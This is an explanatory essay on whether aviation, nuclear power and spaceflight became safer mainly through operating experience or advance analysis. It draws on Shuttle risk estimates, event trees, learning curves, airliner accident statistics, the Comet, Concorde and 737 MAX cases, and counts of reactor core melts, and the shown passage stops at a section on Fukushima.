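# Learning by doing and advance preparation in the safety records of aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight

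## What is learning by doing in safety, and what is advance preparation?

Aircraft, nuclear reactors and rockets all became safer over decades of use. Engineers reduced the danger partly by analysing and testing designs before anyone depended on them, and partly by changing designs after seeing what went wrong in service. How much each method contributed matters to anyone judging a new technology with no service record, or one whose first serious accident would leave nobody able to fix it.

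The Space Shuttle shows how far a risk estimate made in advance can differ from one informed by experience. When the Shuttle began flying in 1981, managers put the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it closer to 1 in 100, according to a news report on the spaceflight site collectSPACE. Thirty years later, Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, recalculated the early risk using what NASA had learned since. Her figure for the first flight was 1 in 12, as reproduced in Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. She was assessing the vehicle as it first flew, so the difference reflects what NASA had learned about it.

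### The terms

Advance preparation is the work people do to make a system safe before they put it to real use, including analysis, design rules, component tests, prototypes and simulation. A cyclist who checks the brakes and studies the map the night before riding to a new job is preparing. Learning by doing is the safety people gain from operating the real system, including from accidents, incidents and uneventful service. The same cyclist skids on wet tram rails in the first week and crosses them at a right angle from then on.

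To tell whether the riding is getting safer, the cyclist has to compare the number of skids with the number of rides. Exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted. The cyclist measures it in rides, aviation in flights, spaceflight in launches, and nuclear power in reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure, so two skids in a week of commuting is a much higher rate than two skids in ten years.

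The tram rails were an example of missed risk, the part of a system's true risk that analysts did not know of or underestimated before the system was used. Underestimated risks matter as much as unknown ones. Benjamin and colleagues classify the causes of both Shuttle losses as underappreciated. Before Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA had seen hot gas get past the booster seals on earlier flights and had accepted it.

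An unrecoverable failure is one after which nobody can correct the system and try again. Someone who wipes the only copy of the family photographs learns to keep backups but has still lost those photographs. An airliner crash is terrible but recoverable by this definition, because investigators and manufacturers survive to change the next aircraft.

Prototypes and test flights count as preparation because they come before real use, but engineers learn from them as they would from service, by running the machine and seeing what breaks. Engineers vary in how much they rely on this kind of learning. Feynman's appendix to the official report on Challenger, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, contrasts two ways of developing an engine. Makers of aircraft engines usually test the materials first, then parts such as bearings, and only then the whole engine, so they find most faults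 early and cheaply. The Shuttle's main engine was put together all at once, with relatively little study of its parts. When turbine blades cracked, the cause might have been the metal, the oxygen, the heat or the vibration, and finding the cause on a complete engine was extremely expensive.

Testing also falls far short of demonstrating the required level of safety. A common requirement for a critical subsystem is a mean time to failure of a billion hours. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, points out that one test unit would have to run without failure for more than 114,000 years to demonstrate this, and that testing many units in parallel would still take impractically long.

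### How probabilistic risk assessment works

Engineers calculate what they cannot test. In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts estimate the probability of an accident by listing the sequences of events that could lead to one and combining the probabilities of the steps. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reduce the method to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first comprehensive assessment of this kind for nuclear plants.

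Its basic diagram is the event tree. The NRC's *Event tree* page defines this as a diagram that starts from an event that challenges the plant and branches at each safety system, depending on whether it works, until every path ends in a safe recovery or in damage to the reactor core. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor loses grid power once in 20 years on average. It has two backup generators, either of which is enough, and each fails to start one time in 100. If both fail, the crew restores power in time nine times out of ten.

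| Grid power lost | Backup generators | Crew | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 per year | at least one starts (0.9999) | no action needed | safe | 0.049995 |
| 0.05 per year | both fail (0.0001) | restores power (0.9) | safe | 0.0000045 |
| 0.05 per year | both fail (0.0001) | does not restore power (0.1) | core damage | 0.0000005 |

The bottom row works out to one core-damage accident in two million years. Analysts then draw a tree for every other starting event they can think of and add up the probabilities of the bad endings. They multiply probabilities where several things must all fail and add them where any one failure is enough. Siriwardana's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a NASA training course, gives the example of a small system of a tank, valves and a pump, with a total failure probability of 1.61 in 100,000. The pump alone accounts for 1 in 100,000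 of that because it has no duplicate. An engineer can see from this that a better pump would reduce the risk more than better valves.

Such an estimate can go wrong because the list is too short. If nobody thinks of a fire that burns through the control cables, no tree contains it and its probability enters the sum as zero, which can only make the total too low. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reviewed the Reactor Safety Study in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* and called it "conceptually impossible" to complete such trees in a mathematical sense. Analysts can aim instead for reasonable assurance that they have omitted only small contributions. The reviewers thought the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, but they also thought the study had greatly understated its margins of error. They could not tell whether its probabilities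 were too high or too low, since it also gave operators no credit for improvising their way out of trouble, which would make the estimated risk too high.

Siu and colleagues defend the method more modestly, arguing that an assessment does not predict the future and that leaving out a scenario does not mean analysts believe it impossible. Listing thousands of sequences reduces the gap in knowledge but does not eliminate it.

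Multiplying probabilities can also make the estimate wrong. The figure of 0.0001 for both generators failing is 1 in 100 times 1 in 100, which is correct only if they fail for unrelated reasons. If one failure in 20 has a cause that disables both, such as a flood in the basement where they stand, both fail about 6 times in 10,000. The estimate of core damage then rises sixfold, although each generator is as reliable as before. Engineers call this common-cause failure. According to Siriwardana, similar components may share a design, maintenance staff, procedures, location and environment.

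This matters because analysts use duplication to claim reliabilities that no test could show. On paper, two components that each fail once in 10,000 trials give a system that fails once in 100 million. Tests can support the first number, but the second depends on assuming that the components fail independently, and Downer argues that nobody can test that assumption to the same standard either.

### Two learning curves

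A learning curve plots the failure rate against accumulated exposure. It usually takes one of two mathematical forms.

The power law came to safety from the study of costs. In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a roughly constant percentage each time the number built doubled. In 1964 J. T. Duane of General Electric noticed a similar pattern in failures. According to NIST, the US standards institute, he plotted the average time between failures against running time on logarithmic scales, and the points fell close to a straight line. In this model, the expected number of failures after exposure t is M(t) = a·t^b, and the failure rate at that moment is a·b·t^(b−1). The growth slope is β = 1 − b, and NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* gives 0.3 to 0.6 as typical during reliability improvement tests. Each doubling of exposure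 multiplies the failure rate by 2^(−β). If β is 0.5, the rate falls by about 29% between the 100th flight and the 200th, and by another 29% between the 200th and the 400th.

On an exponential curve, r(n) = r₀·e^(−cn), the rate halves after a fixed amount of exposure, regardless of how much came before. Benjamin and colleagues fitted this curve to the early flights of four launch programmes and found c = 0.018, which means the rate halves about every 40 flights. A rocket that starts with a 1 in 10 chance of loss would reach 1 in 20 after 40 flights, 1 in 40 after 80 and 1 in 80 after 120.

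The choice of curve can change a forecast considerably, as it does for the Shuttle's main engine. Feynman counted about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 in the first half and 3 in the second. On a power law, doubling the exposure multiplied the total by 16/13 (a growth slope of 0.7), so doubling it again would bring the total to between 19 and 20, or nearly four more failures. On an exponential, each block of 125,000 seconds has 3/13 as many failures as the one before, which leaves less than one failure in the next 250,000 seconds. Both curves fit the record perfectly because it has only two points. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one more surprise.

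The gains should slow down as the remaining faults get rarer. Engineers make a system more reliable by running it, seeing it fail, finding the cause and redesigning it, and *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* explains that rarer faults take longer to appear. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 flights needs on the order of 10,000 flights to appear. According to *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling*, even the power law overstates growth, because it assumes that the failure rate keeps falling, when growth more often stops. The rocket figures do not contradict this, because Benjamin and colleagues fitted their exponential only to the stretch in which missed risk far outweighed known risk.

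Exposure also doesn't reduce risk unless somebody notices the warning signs and acts on them. Feynman found that officials treated each flight that survived a damaged seal as evidence that the damage was acceptable. He compared this to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. Hamlin calculated that the Shuttle barely became safer over its first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main sources of risk.

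### Starting level and slope

Every learning curve has a starting level, which is the failure rate at first use, and a slope, which is how fast the rate falls from there. Advance preparation mostly sets the starting level, while learning by doing affects the slope. The curves that Benjamin and colleagues fitted to the American Delta rocket and to the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family have the same slope but start at 36% and 72%, respectively. On those fits, Delta's lower starting level keeps its risk at half the Soviet figure for as long as the curves hold.

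Delta's start also shows why learning by doing and advance preparation are hard to separate. Its designers began from an older rocket, Thor, which had failed in five of ten launches in its first year, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. This was preparation for Delta, but it drew on what Thor's failures had taught. Some preparation depends less on experience in service. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that reliability growth can include improvements that designers make by analysis before any physical test, a useful view for systems such as satellites that are hard to test in operation.

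If the first serious failure is unrecoverable, there is no later improvement from experience, and the initial level of safety matters far more. Models of when to take a step that carries this risk therefore rely on a risk-reduction curve, which gives the probability of catastrophe as a function of preparation time.

### The claim and the evidence that would test it

The claim to test is that accident rates in aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight fell mainly because of experience. Downer makes a strong version of this claim for airliners, arguing that manufacturers and regulators get them to be extraordinarily reliable by drawing on service experience, although the official account credits tests and models.

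A falling risk curve is weak evidence of learning by doing, because materials, instruments and computers improve over the same years in which exposure accumulates. In Duane's data, for example, early risk was as much as 12 times mature risk. Benjamin and colleagues assumed, by analogy with the Shuttle, that better technology explained a factor of 2, and they attributed the remaining factor of 6 to missed risk. If they had assumed a factor of 4 for technology, the factor attributed to missed risk would have been 3.

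Better evidence for learning by doing would come from tracing safety improvements to specific events, such as a design change made after an accident whose cause was missing from the earlier analysis or badly underrated in it. The evidence would also be stronger if radically new designs were less safe at first than modest revisions of old ones, even after careful preparation, and if safety improved more slowly where there was little operating experience to learn from.

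Any large improvement that came from studying accidents before they happened would count against the claim. Siu and colleagues say this has happened in nuclear power, where analyses of hypothetical accidents, as well as real ones, led to major safety changes. A dangerous system that ran safely from its first day, with no close predecessor to learn from, would be even stronger evidence against the claim.

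## How did airliners become so safe?

Jets have made enough flights that their safety can be measured directly from accident counts. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 645 fatal accidents in 998 million departures from 1959 to the end of 2025. It covers jets above about 27 tonnes, excluding Soviet, Russian and Chinese designs. The 2004 edition lists 516 fatal accidents in 430 million departures up to the end of 2003, or about 1.2 per million. Subtracting those totals leaves 129 in 568 million since then, or about 0.23 per million.

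The early jets were far worse than either average. By 2003 airlines had lost 124 Boeing 707s and 720s, a rate of 9.15 hull losses per million departures. A hull loss is an aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond economic repair, whether or not anyone died. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* puts the rate of fatal accidents at 0.39 per million flights in 2005 and 0.09 in 2025.

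If the rate of fatal accidents followed a power law, Boeing's two totals imply a growth slope of about 0.7, meaning the rate fell by about 40% with each doubling of the number of flights. That is steeper than the 0.3 to 0.6 that NIST gives as typical for reliability tests. But as with the Shuttle's engine, two points can't confirm that the curve is a power law, and better technology accounts for part of the slope.

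Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT measured the chance that a passenger who boards a flight will die on it. Their paper, *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, came out in August 2024, and MIT News' *Study* gives the figures:

| Years | Risk of death per boarding | Improvement on previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
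| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

The risk has roughly halved each decade and is now about a thirty-ninth of what it was. But in 2018–2022 the risk per boarding in the least safe group of countries was still 36.5 times that in the safest. Airlines everywhere buy jets from the same few manufacturers, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in aircraft age, training, maintenance, airports and air traffic control.

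IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, with 394 deaths on board. Its count includes turboprops, which have accidents about four times as often as jets. Over the five years to 2025 there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–2016. The rate of all accidents, most of them not fatal, has barely changed. It was 1.32 per million flights in 2025, compared with a ten-year average of 1.31 in IATA's *Safety Report* (2026). This rate may hide some improvement, because IATA has kept its damage threshold at $1 million since 2005 and inflation brings increasingly mild accidents into the count.

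Boeing's and Airbus' figures for 2025 also need correcting because they leave out Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787 that crashed just after take-off that June, killing 260 people. Both manufacturers excluded it because investigators had not yet classified the cause. Airbus counted three accidents in 35.2 million flights, a rate of 0.09 per million flights, and including this crash raises the rate to 0.11.

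### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952, and within two years three of them had broken up in the air. Yet its designers had built the cabin to withstand a higher multiple of its working pressure than any country required, according to a passage of the official inquiry quoted by Bozovic in *Remembering the Comet*.

A cabin that strong will not burst when it is first pressurised, but it can still fail from fatigue. Metal that easily survives one heavy load can crack after thousands of lighter ones, and a pressurised cabin stretches and relaxes on every flight. De Havilland aimed for a safe life of 10,000 such cycles, according to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*.

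The company's tests were falsely reassuring because engineers used the same section of cabin to test both strength and fatigue. They first loaded it to twice its working pressure. This stretched the metal at the window corners, where stress was highest, slightly too far for it to spring back fully, which made it more resistant to fatigue. The section therefore lasted longer under repeated pressurisation than the cabins of aircraft in service would.

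A Comet first broke up in May 1953, in a storm near Calcutta, and the storm is still the official cause. On 10 January 1954, another Comet with 35 people on board broke up near the island of Elba, about 20 minutes after leaving Rome. The airline withdrew its Comets while de Havilland modified every part that might have caused the break-up, without knowing which one had. The aircraft went back into service in late March, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. On 8 April, another Comet broke up near Naples.

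This time the investigators looked for the cause before anyone proposed a remedy. Salvage crews searched the seabed off Elba with an underwater television camera and had recovered 70% of the aircraft by the end of August. At Farnborough, engineers put a complete Comet in a tank of water and raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate flights. The aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. After 1,830 more simulated ones, its fuselage split at the corner of an escape-hatch window, at less than a third of the intended life. The court of inquiry concluded that fatigue of the pressure cabin had destroyed the Elba aircraft, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1955). It could give no definite cause for the Naples loss because nobody could salvage the wreck.

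Any opening cut into the skin of a pressurised cabin was a danger, and changing the shape of the Comet's passenger windows would not have removed it. Popular accounts usually blame square passenger windows, and Downer repeats a version of this, attributing the oval windows on all airliners to two losses in 1953 and 1954. But the piece of the Elba aircraft described in Science Museum's *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks* has its cracks around hatches for direction-finding equipment, and the aircraft in the tank failed at an escape hatch. Window corners were also a real weakness, and Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962) studied cracks there in another Comet cabin in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*.

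The more general change was in testing. In November 1954 The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, quoted an expert who had examined the Comet and advised sacrificing one complete aircraft of every new design to find its fatigue life. Manufacturers now do this routinely. The redesigned Comet 4 took four years, and by then the Boeing 707 and Douglas DC-8 had taken the market.

By the standard set out earlier, the Comet is good evidence for learning by doing, because engineers changed their designs after accidents whose cause they had badly underestimated. It is also evidence that better preparation would have worked. Within eleven weeks of the Naples accident, a cabin being tested in a tank on the ground developed the decisive crack. De Havilland could have run much the same test before 1952 on a cabin that nobody had overloaded first, but people were not convinced that the test was worth sacrificing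 an aircraft until after the accidents.

### Downer's explanation

Downer is puzzled that once an airliner model has flown long enough to check, its safety record usually matches the reliability calculated beforehand. No test programme could establish the billion-hour reliability that the FAA requires of safety-critical systems, and even the tests that do exist are disputed. To check that an engine can swallow a bird, for example, engineers fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, and experts have argued for years about which birds to use, how many, and how fast. The calculations rest on thousands of such tests, so they ought to be unreliable.

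He answers that, in practice, the FAA relies on the performance of earlier aircraft rather than on the calculations. In his account, the agency satisfies itself that the proposed changes will do no harm and assumes that the new aircraft will be about as reliable as the old ones. An insurer sets a new driver's premium in much the same way, from the records of similar drivers.

This only works if new aircraft closely resemble old ones, and Downer argues that manufacturers have been refining one basic airframe for almost seventy years. Composite materials and fly-by-wire controls, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, would each have saved weight and fuel, but manufacturers didn't adopt them until air forces had used both for decades.

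Stability matters for improving aircraft as well as for judging them, because many lessons from accidents are very specific. In 1988 part of the cabin roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The industry had known about cabin fatigue for 34 years, but it had missed how metal fatigues around a particular arrangement of rivets, with particular manufacturing flaws, in damp and salty air. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a disaster*, uses the case to argue that some failures are not errors that anybody could have foreseen. What the industry learned about those rivets is useful only as long as manufacturers keep using similar ones.

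Downer distinguishes predicting reliability from achieving it. To predict how often a new model will fail, a regulator needs a similar older model and a good record of its failures. To make the new model safer, engineers also have to investigate those failures and correct the design, and rare failures appear only after a great many flights.

The weak point in this argument is how much a design can change and still count as stable. Slayton and Spinardi's study of Boeing's 787 Dreamliner found that many aviation engineers saw the move to composites as a radical innovation. Downer acknowledges this in a footnote, but replies that the material had a long military history. If the engineers are right, the 787 is a problem for his argument, because Boeing's tables show no hull losses for it up to the end of 2025, apart from the Air India crash, which is unclassified. If Downer is right, a design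 can change a great deal and still count as stable, provided that somebody else has tried the changes first.

### Concorde

Concorde is Downer's main example of what happens when designers depart from the standard airframe. Flying at more than twice the speed of other airliners required a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys, unusual landing gear and a nose that moved so that pilots could see the runway. Only 14 Concordes entered service, and in 27 years they had one serious accident, at Paris in July 2000. That record is worse than it sounds because they flew so little.

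Downer puts Concorde's total at about 50,000 flights, against 232 million for the Boeing 737 over the same period. The first number is too low and the second too high. According to British Airways' *Celebrating Concorde*, British Airways alone made just under 50,000 Concorde flights, and Air France flew the aircraft too. Boeing's 2004 summary gives Concorde one loss and a rate of 11.36 per million departures, which implies about 88,000 flights. The same tables imply somewhat over 100 million flights for the 737 by the end of 2003. Downer's 232 million would be more than half of the flights by all jets in Boeing's count since 1959.

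His conclusion still holds after the correction. Concorde's loss rate was about seven times the average for all jets (1.65 per million) and about 30 times that of the 737 models introduced in the 1980s (0.37). But Concorde's rate is based on a single crash. Even if it had been as safe as the average jet, it would have had about a one in seven chance of at least one loss in its 88,000 flights. The Soviet supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, adds a little support for his conclusion. It crashed twice in its lifetime, but it made only 55 passenger flights, too few to give a meaningful rate.

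The causes of the Paris crash are more informative than the rate. Harvard Magazine's *When Systems Fracture* describes how a strip of titanium on the runway set off the chain of failures by cutting a tyre, whose fragments struck the wing. Concorde tyres had already burst on take-off four times between 1979 and 1981, according to Himal Southasian's *The Concorde and the nuclear reactor*. Those bursts were precursors, events that include some of the steps of an accident but stop short of one. Regulators withdrew Concorde's certificate only after the crash, and the fleet stayed grounded for more than a year while engineers modified it.

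This fits Downer's account only in part. A small fleet does gather experience slowly, and operators of a type that flew as much as the 737 would probably have had to deal with the problem sooner. But Concorde's operators did not need more flights to discover the problem, because they had seen tyres burst two decades earlier. Whatever they changed in response was not enough.

### Aircraft generations

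If experience carries over from old designs to new ones, each new generation of aircraft should start out safer than the last. Airbus sorts jets into four generations by their cockpit and control technology and gives a ten-year average fatal accident rate for each. For the two oldest generations, the table uses the last value Airbus gives, from when they were still flying in large numbers.

| Generation | First in service | Main technology | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
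|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | dials and early autopilots | 2.45 | about 1981 |
| 2 | 1964 | fuller autopilot and automatic throttle | 1.11 | about 2008 |
| 3 | 1980 | electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 | 1988 | fly-by-wire | 0.04 | 2025 |

The fairest comparison is between the third and fourth generations, because both figures cover the same years, with the same airports and air traffic control. Fourth-generation aircraft have fewer than a third as many fatal accidents per flight. Some of that gap may come from differences between airlines, since those with less money tend to fly older jets. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Its figure leaves out Air India 171.

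These averages begin only in a generation's tenth year, so they do not show how safe an aircraft is when it first enters service. Boeing's figures for individual models come closer to showing this. The A320neo, a version of the Airbus A320 with new engines, entered service in 2016 and has had one hull loss in roughly 25 million flights. The Boeing 707 and 720 had 124 in about 14 million. The A320neo reached its lower rate without a long series of losses of its own because its design already included the lessons from older aircraft. Learning by doing on those aircraft had become advance preparation for the new one, and it lowered the starting accident rate.

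Engineers designed some safety technologies to prevent kinds of accident that investigators had been recording for years, and Airbus' figures show lower rates of those accidents in the jets that have them. In the early decades, crews often flew aircraft that were working properly into hills or the sea because they had lost track of where they were. Third-generation jets have displays that show the aircraft's position and a system that warns of rising ground, and their rate of such accidents is 87% lower than the second generation's. Fourth-generation jets have computers that stop the pilot from pushing the aircraft beyond safe limits, and their rate of accidents from loss of control in flight is 91% lower than the third generation's.

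This supports Downer's view that accidents are the industry's main source of knowledge. It fits less well with his emphasis on stable design, because the large improvements came when engineers used new technology to remove a known danger. Keeping the airframe familiar may well have prevented new dangers, but it can't explain why existing dangers declined so much.

His argument also covers less of the record than it seems to, because it concerns mechanical failure and most accidents have had other causes. Investigators determined a primary cause for 136 hull losses between 1994 and 2003. According to Boeing's tally of their findings, the primary cause was the flight crew in 62% of these and the aircraft in 14%. Much of the improvement therefore had to come from how people fly. In the 1970s the industry began to work on how crews communicate and share tasks, and by the 1980s training in this,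 known as crew resource management, had become standard.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had everything that, in Downer's account, makes a new aircraft safe. It was a revision of a model that had been in service since the 1960s and had made well over a hundred million flights. Yet two MAXs crashed within five months, and by the end of 2025 the type still had 0.27 fatal hull losses per million departures, compared with 0.08 for the 737s it replaced.

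Boeing gave the MAX larger engines and mounted them further forward, which tended to pitch the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. The software used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring the wing's angle to the airflow.

Boeing's engineers considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. They assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement of the tail within seconds and switch off the motor that drove it, as they had learned to do on earlier 737s. Because the fault was manageable on that assumption, it did not get the scrutiny that a potentially catastrophic one would have had. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed the assessment in 2019 and reported that Boeing had tested the failure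 on pilots in a simulator by making the tail move, but without imitating the false sensor reading that would cause the movement in service. The test pilots therefore never faced the other alarms that the same reading would set off.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea soon after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, so the MCAS software repeatedly pushed it down while the crew tried to make sense of several simultaneous warnings. The FAA then ordered airlines to add instructions for this failure to the flight manual, and the aircraft kept flying. In March 2019 the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines crew after take-off from Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to Key.Aero's *Aviation safety*.

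Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once for each high reading, and it can no longer overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls. Pilots must practise the failure in a simulator before they fly the aircraft.

Downer attributes the two crashes to "avoidable design shortcomings" in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, an essay prompted by a panel that blew out of another MAX in January 2024. He sees them as signs that Boeing has been losing the habits that made its aircraft safe, rather than as accidents whose causes only experience could reveal. There is a good case for calling them avoidable, since Boeing could easily have run a simulator session with a realistic sensor failure, just as de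 Havilland could have run a proper fatigue test.

The crashes also expose a weakness in certifying aircraft by their resemblance to earlier ones. Downer touches on this in the same essay when he says that regulators could never fully define a "light modification". The 737's long record was good evidence about the parts that had stayed the same, but it offered little evidence about new software, and it made the assumption about pilots look better tested than it was. The A320neo, also an old design with new engines, has had no comparable problem. A good predecessor helps a great deal, but someone still has to work out which parts of its record apply to the new aircraft.

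Both the Comet and the MAX carried passengers after a first crash that was unexplained or only partly explained, and both crashed again before anyone had fixed the cause. How much people learn from an accident depends on how fast investigators work and whether airlines and regulators wait for their findings before letting the aircraft fly.

### Late and missing accident reports

The industry now learns less than it could from many accidents. Under the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation, the country where an accident happens is normally responsible for investigating it and publishing a report. IATA found that only 63% of investigations into accidents from 2019 to 2023 had led to a report that met these obligations. Some reports are late, some never become public, and some contain no clear recommendations.

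Africa has the lowest share of completed reports (19%) and the highest accident rate (9.37 per million flights over the five years to 2025), but the other regions do not follow this pattern, so the figures do not show that missing reports cause accidents. The former Soviet states in the Commonwealth of Independent States complete the most reports (81%) and have the second-highest accident rate (2.26). North Asia, which includes China, completes 67% and has the lowest rate (0.18). Poor countries may find it hard to pay for either investigators or safe airports.

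We should also not expect a close match within regions, because airlines in North Asia fly the same models as airlines in Europe and America and so benefit from investigations carried out there. Likewise, everyone who flies the same type of aircraft loses out when a report is missing. IATA has begun to collect the safety recommendations from final reports in a single database, but this does not help with accidents that never get a final report. IATA's director general, Willie Walsh, has called for international help for countries that lack the capacity to investigate.

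## Did reactors melt down more often than predicted, and what did the industry learn?

Reactors have had far fewer accidents than jets, and far less operating time. The world's roughly 400 power reactors add only about 400 reactor-years of experience a year. A core melts when it loses its cooling, because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. Even the longest lists include only about a dozen core melts. With so few cases, people who agree on the facts can still differ by a factor of four on how often reactors melt down.

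### The 1975 estimate

Before the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), American regulators did not try to calculate how likely a core melt was. According to *No Undue Risk*, the NRC's history of its safety rules, designers had to show that a plant could survive the worst accident engineers thought credible, the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. The study covered many more accidents. Its analysts used two plants as models, a Westinghouse pressurised-water reactor and a General Electric boiling-water reactor. They drew event trees and estimated the probabilities from the records of operating plants.

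The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) estimated the chance of a core melt at 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year, or one melt every 20,000 reactor-years, with an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, or about one every 3,300 (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012, *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*). It also found that small pipe breaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that regulators had concentrated on.

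In 1979, after critics questioned the study's data and completeness, the NRC withdrew its support for the summary, which compared nuclear power favourably with other hazards. It continued to endorse the main report.

### Counting the melts

By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At the predicted rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, they should have had about 0.7 meltdowns. They had more than that under any definition of a meltdown, but how many more depends on the definition.

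Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2018), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, count only three meltdowns: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The total is five if each of the three reactors that melted at Fukushima counts separately. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque use a list of ten accidents by Thomas Cochran, a nuclear specialist at an American environmental group, which includes partial melts going back to 1959 and counts Fukushima once. *General Conclusions*, a survey chapter on nuclear accidents, gives 11 melts in 14,400 reactor-years. Cochran's list also gives 11 if it counts each Fukushima reactor and leaves out a small experimental reactor in Idaho that never supplied the grid.

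| What counts | Melts | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Multiple of the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three best-known accidents | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| The same, with each Fukushima reactor separate | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 7 |
| Cochran's list, with Fukushima as one | 10 | 14,500 | 1 in 1,450 | 14 |
| Every melted core in a grid-connected reactor | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 | 15 |

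Three accidents are weak evidence against the study. If the true rate were its central estimate of one in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be about 4%. At the study's upper bound we would expect four or five, so three is well within its stated margin. Eleven melts are much harder to reconcile with the study. If they were independent, the chance of so many would be less than one in a billion at the central estimate and about one in 200 at the upper bound.

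About 400 reactors have now run for another 15 years without a core melting. That lowers the rate to roughly one accident per 7,000 reactor-years on the shortest list and one melted core per 1,900 reactor-years on the longest.

The gap between predicted and actual accidents is wider for those that release a lot of radiation. Sornette and colleagues take one per 100,000 reactor-years as the most cautious of the usual estimates, which implies about 0.1 such accidents over the history of nuclear power. They count two to four, but warn that statistics based on so few accidents are unreliable.

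How soon to expect another accident also depends on its severity. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) uses the international scale of nuclear events, which runs from 1 to 7. In a random five-year period, the historical chance of at least one accident somewhere in the world was 14% for level 7 and 67% for level 4 or above.

### Do old designs and shared sites count?

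The longer lists include many reactors of kinds that the 1975 study did not cover. Half of Cochran's ten accidents happened before 1970, in reactors that were experimental or cooled by liquid sodium or gas. The Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design with no secondary containment, and in some conditions its power rose as its cooling water boiled. Only three of the ten accidents happened in light-water power reactors, the general type that the study modelled and that most countries now use. These were Three Mile Island, Greifswald in East Germany in 1989, and Fukushima.

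The fairest test of the study would use only American light-water reactors, which have run for well over 4,000 reactor-years with one meltdown, at Three Mile Island. If the study's central estimate was right, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time was about one in five, so this record neither refutes nor confirms the estimate.

Blandford and May (2012), in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, note that people outside the country where an accident happened commonly respond that they don't build or operate their reactors that way. Downer replies that anyone who excludes accidents in other designs should also exclude the years in which those designs ran safely. If Chernobyl is dropped from the count, the safe years of every reactor like it should be dropped too, and after enough exclusions hardly any record is left.

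Fukushima is better counted as three meltdowns than as one when comparing the record with the 1975 estimate, because that estimate was a rate per reactor. The three meltdowns were not independent, since one tsunami flooded the backup power equipment for several reactors at once, so an analysis that requires independent events should count them as one accident. Rose and Sweeting also discuss whether accidents at the same site are independent in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*. Sornette and colleagues point out that risk assessments usually model one reactor at a time and so miss accidents that spread across a site. Counting Fukushima once would hide the kind of common-cause failure that those assessments left out.

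*Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (Raju, 2016) concludes that the record rules out the industry's estimates with very high confidence, even if safety standards have changed over time and differ between regions. Whether this is right depends on which estimate is tested. The world has had several meltdowns in about 20,000 reactor-years, which easily rules out an estimate of one in ten million reactor-years. The same record is much weaker evidence against an estimate of one in 20,000 with a wide margin of error.

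### How much did Fukushima change the risk?

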